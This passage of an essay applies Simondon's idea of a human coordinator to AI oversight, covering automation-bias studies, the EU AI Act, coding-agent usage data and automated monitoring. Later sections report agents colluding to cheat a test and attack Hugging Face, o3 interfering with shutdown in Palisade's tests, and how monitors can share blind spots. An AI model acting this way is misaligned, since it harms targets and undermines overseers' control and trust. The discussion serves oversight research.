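Most of these failures happened to people who were waiting for a machine to go wrong or deciding whether to accept its advice. Simondon could say that these failures only confirm his view of overseers. He would still need evidence that people do better when they take part in the work, and some evidence of this exists.

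In the flight experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the release of the weapon. Pilots who kept control of the release responded faster to a separate monitoring task. Adaptive automation, which changes the division of work while the system runs, also seems to help. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, blames many of automation's bad effects on designers who fix its type and level permanently.

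Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants flew a simulator for three half-hour sessions while an automatic system monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, they were all poor at noticing its failures. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they noticed significantly more of its failures than participants who had never done the monitoring themselves. This procedure closely resembles Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of hands-on control in each shift.

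Taking part isn't always better. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people tried different ways of dividing a control task with a computer. Letting the computer carry out the actions improved performance under normal conditions but made it harder to recover when the computer failed. This result supports Simondon. But performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, and people had more situation awareness when the computer chose between the options. Working closely with a machine can evidently distract people too. Research on cars doesn't settle the matter either, as Vasta and Biondi describe earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025).

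How people use an AI system may matter more than how much of the work they keep. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI group finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Within that group, developers who had the assistant write the code learned least, while those who asked it to explain things did nearly as well as those who worked without it. These subgroups were small, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

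None of these experiments quite tests the coordinator. In adaptive automation, a computer or the experimenter usually decides when the person takes a turn. Simondon's coordinator makes that decision, and does it for several machines at once. The closest experiment I[...]

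## What is left for a human coordinator of AI agents

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses who can get a loan. Simondon only proposed that a person should work among machines, whereas authorities will be able to fine companies that don't provide for the oversight the Act requires. Experiments show, however, that people often supervise AI badly.

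### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The duty is in Article 14. In the amended text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must also supply it in a form that enables those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour;
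- stay aware that they may be prone to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Suppose a bank's system recommends refusing a loan to a nurse. The loan officer should know that the system does badly with people who have several part-time employers. She should be able to see that the low score reflects irregular pay and not missed repayments, and she should be free to grant the loan anyway. If the system starts refusing every nurse, somebody has to be able to switch it off.

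When a system identifies someone by face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control. In Skitka's flight experiment, adding a second crew member didn't reduce mistakes. But those pairs worked side by side, and separate checks may work better.

These duties don't apply yet. Most high-risk uses were due to be covered from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force that July. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices. So no court has had to decide what "effectively overseen" means.

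While the Act was still a draft, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubted that such rules would work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, whose published version of 2022 covers 41 policies, Green (2021) concluded that people can't do the oversight the policies require. He also concluded that relying on this oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for vendors and agencies to escape blame. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before adopting an algorithm. In 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that oversight also fails because the overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (quoted in Ford School, 2025).

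Green's review predates AI agents, but later writers have found similar problems in the final Act. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise it for unevenly dividing responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The division matters because an employer who allows a loan officer ninety seconds per case can undo any warning the provider wrote. Knowing about the bias may not be enough either, since students still missed as many unannounced events after Skitka explained it to them.

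Inspectors will also find it hard to tell whether oversight works. They can easily check that a stop button exists, but they would have to run something like an experiment to find out whether people press it at the right moment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses this choice between simple checklists and resource-intensive tests. American policymakers have the same problem. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions their assumption that accountability stays intact as long as a person reviews the output.

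### Supervisor or coordinator?

Simondon contrasted the conductor of an orchestra with an overseer of slaves. If we apply his contrast, the person Article 14 describes falls between the two. She must understand the system's limits, which a slave overseer didn't need to do. But most of her other duties are to accept, reject or cut off the output of a single system, and Article 14 doesn't require her to adjust one system to another.

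This omission matters when several systems work together. Suppose a company has one agent score job applicants, a second invite the best to interviews and a third send rejections to the rest. The first agent leaves the score blank if it can't read a CV, and the third treats a blank as a zero. Each agent does what its maker intended, so someone who oversaw only one of them might find nothing to override. Somebody has to notice that every applicant with an unreadable CV is being rejected, and then change what the first agent sends or how the third reads it. Simondon would have called this making the machines compatible.

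The Act covers the people affected by a coordinator's decisions, whom Simondon neglected. Its oversight is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of these people, including the applicants.

### How people direct agents

Programmers have given agents more work than most other people, so most of the evidence comes from them. Much of it comes through Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and benefits if customers think agents are easy to direct. The company also had Claude classify the sessions, because its privacy rules limit what its researchers can read.

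Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each instruction led to about ten actions. For example, a user might ask for a page where customers can cancel an order, and add that nobody may cancel after dispatch. The agent then chooses which files to change, writes the code and tests it.

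Sessions went better when the user knew the subject. When Claude rated the user a novice, 15% of sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28–33% when it rated the user intermediate or higher. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while other users abandoned 5–7%. This fits Simondon's demand that a conductor know the piece.

Simondon wanted the coordinator to know the machines, but these users mainly needed to know the task. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it breaks one. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and others 29%. However, the expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that was going badly could make its user look like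 a novice.

By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Users may be approving requests without checking them, but the high rate could also be sensible if most requests are harmless. To tell which, we would need to know how many of the harmful requests users refused.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible,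 but part of the increase in interruptions has a simpler explanation. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing approval, so they have less need to interrupt it.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Most often it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. When people interrupted, they most often supplied missing technical context or a correction. In Simondon's terms, the agent's questions open a margin of indeterminacy for the user, at points in the work that no designer fixed in advance. Anthropic concedes, however, that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask necessary ones.

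Agents are doing more of the work inside AI companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the agent completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured had reached the next level, where a system would find a problem, decide what work was needed, do it and deploy the result with no human involvement. Anthropic made the ratings with its own models, and it has reasons to want both a high figure and a low one, since rapid progress pleases investors and may worry regulators.

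OpenAI has a similar interest. That same month it announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But according to Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (September 2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. The figure leaves out failed tasks, so it doesn't show how often intervention made the difference.

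### More code than people can review

When a programmer proposes a change to a shared program, a colleague normally reads it before it is accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this form of oversight came under strain at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

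The company reached its goal only in the tenth month. By then, it attributed about 90% of changes to AI in its own labels. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
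| An automated system reviewed the change | 19% | 84% |

Combining the shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the effect. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. The number that went without human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, while the number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65.

As far as He and colleagues could measure, quality didn't suffer. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change went in. This is modest evidence that the company could do without some of the old reviews. But these measures can miss faults that take months to appear, and they don't show whether anyone still understands the program well enough to repair it.

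Other studies disagree on whether AI-written code takes more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on programmers' views of such reviews, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, though reviews of AI-written changes took about 20% longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites evidence that people who get involved often steer the agent instead of checking its code independently. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most changes people made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the existing code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

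The same bottleneck has appeared at Anthropic, where The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review now limits how fast the work goes. The arithmetic is simple. If a change takes six hours to write and two to review, and an agent cuts the writing to 36 minutes, the total falls from 8 hours to 2.6. Writing has become ten times faster, but the whole job is only about three times faster. If writing took no time at all, the job would still take two hours, so a company that wants to go faster has to shorten the review. (The hours are invented.)

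### Agents that organised without a person

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a difficult cybersecurity test and meant each one to work alone. About 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed the events. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected to find a few separate escapes, or several agents that had all started from one. Instead, she and her fellow investigators found large teams of agents working on ways to cheat in the test.

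The agents also divided the work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which one agent passed its accumulated work to a successor with more computing power, and the successor assigned jobs to other agents.

None of this comes from the literature on Simondon, but his terms apply quite easily. The agents exchanged information and adjusted their work to one another, so by his usual criterion they were an ensemble. No person interpreted them to one another, and an agent did the part of the coordinator's job that involves deciding who does what. This is strong evidence against the claim that a group of open machines needs a human to work together. A defender of the claim could reply that people built the agents and set the test. That is true, but those people then left the agents to work alone, whereas Simondon wanted the inventor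 to stay with the machines.

The incident also raises a problem for Simondon's praise of openness. Each agent was useful for the test because it could respond to text, but the same ability let it respond to messages from agents it was never supposed to interact with. Simondon said that a machine's margin has to lie at the right points in its operation. He was thinking about points where a signal would have no effect, not about signals that work but come from the wrong sender.

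The incident also doesn't fit the robot myth very well. The agents caused real trouble for Hugging Face, but they didn't revolt in Simondon's sense, which requires a change of aims. Agents that cheat in a test are still trying to do well in it.

People did eventually act as interpreters, because someone had to explain the agents' conduct to OpenAI and the public. The outside team took six days to do this. One person reading 70,000 messages at thirty seconds each would need almost fifteen working weeks. Most of what agents write to one another is readable in principle, unlike the pulses between two oscillators, but nobody was reading these messages in time to stop the attack.

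### Whether the role will last

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and other technologies that took decades to spread, and they expect people to keep a central role. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory machines turned many manual workers into machine operators. They don't think control requires a person to watch every action. Engineers already control systems in other ways, such as restricting what a program may access, and companies have a commercial reason to do the same because an uncontrollable AI system makes too many expensive mistakes.

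The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes the opposite outcome. AI systems at a fictional company take over AI research until most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully. Some employees slow the work by trying to manage it, while others watch the results improve on their screens. The scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, and its main forecasters have since revised their dates more than once.

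The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises three scenarios described by Anthropic. In the first, progress stalls, which the company thinks unlikely. In the second, people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems take over their own improvement entirely. Anthropic sees itself in the second scenario.

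Figures on present use give both sides some support. People still make most of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions, and OpenAI's agents still need help with many long tasks. But the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

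The 70% share of planning may be a poor guide to how much of the human coordinator's role will last. A person who orders a house makes most of the decisions about what to build, and will keep making them however good builders become, because it is her house. But her share of those decisions would stay the same even if each one led to a thousand actions instead of ten and she understood less and less of what the builders were doing. The share therefore doesn't show whether she can follow the work, as Simondon's coordinator must.

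A better test would compare similar long tasks with and without human intervention, including tasks where the goal turns out to be ambiguous or circumstances change. If the tasks go just as well without it, Narayanan and Kapoor's case will rest on reasons other than performance, such as law or responsibility. If they go worse, we should expect companies to keep paying for coordinators. The comparison would have to be repeated with each new generation of models, since a result from 2026 may not hold in 2028.

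### AI systems that oversee AI systems

Companies already use AI to check work that people have no time to check. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. If a person spent five seconds checking each decision, the job would have taken about 8,700 people working full-time for the month.

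According to the company's figures in Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system looks for trouble that develops more slowly and sends about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week.

Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research had tested a similar arrangement in *AI Control* (2023). They assumed that a strong model might be trying to slip sabotage into its code, and had a weaker, trusted model look for it. People had time to examine only a few of the results, so the weaker model's main use was to choose which ones. The method's great advantage is that it doesn't require the strong model to be honest, but it does require the weaker one to recognise sabotage that may be cleverer than anything it could write.

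Adding more monitors helps less if they share the same weaknesses. Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful action in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same ones, because a single company trained both on similar data, one in ten still gets through. Anthropic's rate of blocked actions doesn't show which case applies, because it counts only the actions the monitors caught. The July incident adds the worry that systems their makers intended to keep apart may start to cooperate.

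Outsiders could at least check such figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several other organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to its employees'. This is closer to Green's institutional oversight than to a person with a stop button, though Green wanted the public to approve a system before anyone used it.

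### What Simondon adds to the "human in the loop"

Simondon placed the person between machines and gave her the job of adjusting how they affect one another. The phrase "human in the loop" suggests instead one person approving or rejecting the actions of one machine. Applied to AI agents, Simondon's view implies that a company reviewing its safeguards should ask who approves an agent's actions, and also which agents can send messages to which others, how each interprets those messages, and who can change this. Approving actions one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem with the blank scores.

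His account of the two oscillators also suggests a job that people could still do at Anthropic's scale. Just as the technician sets one oscillator's sensitivity to the other, somebody has to decide how suspicious a transcript must look before a person reviews it. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. If reviewers received 500 transcripts a week instead of 50, the company would need ten times as many reviewers. To set the threshold well, somebody has to understand the agents, the monitors and the reviewers.

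Simondon gives much less help with speed. His conductor slows the players down or hurries them while they play, but an agent can finish a damaging action before a person has read the request for it. Bainbridge is more useful here because she demands a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. Simondon also gives little help with scale, since he wrote about the machines around a person and never said how many coordinators 30,000 agents would need or who would coordinate those people.

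Simondon offers nothing on systems that resist correction, because he thought machines couldn't revolt. But a system can resist being stopped without acquiring any new aims. In tests that Palisade Research reported in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was solving mathematical problems when it was warned that its computer would soon shut down. It interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The situation was artificial and newer models have replaced o3, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents resist in ordinary use. The tests do show that a stop button can fail because the system interferes with it, as well as through a mechanical fault.

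Unlike a conductor, who can trust what he hears from the oboe, someone who coordinates AI agents can't always trust their reports on their own work. She would need records that the agents can't alter and a way to cut off their access from outside. Simondon's coordinator needed neither, because a relay can't conceal whether its contact is open.
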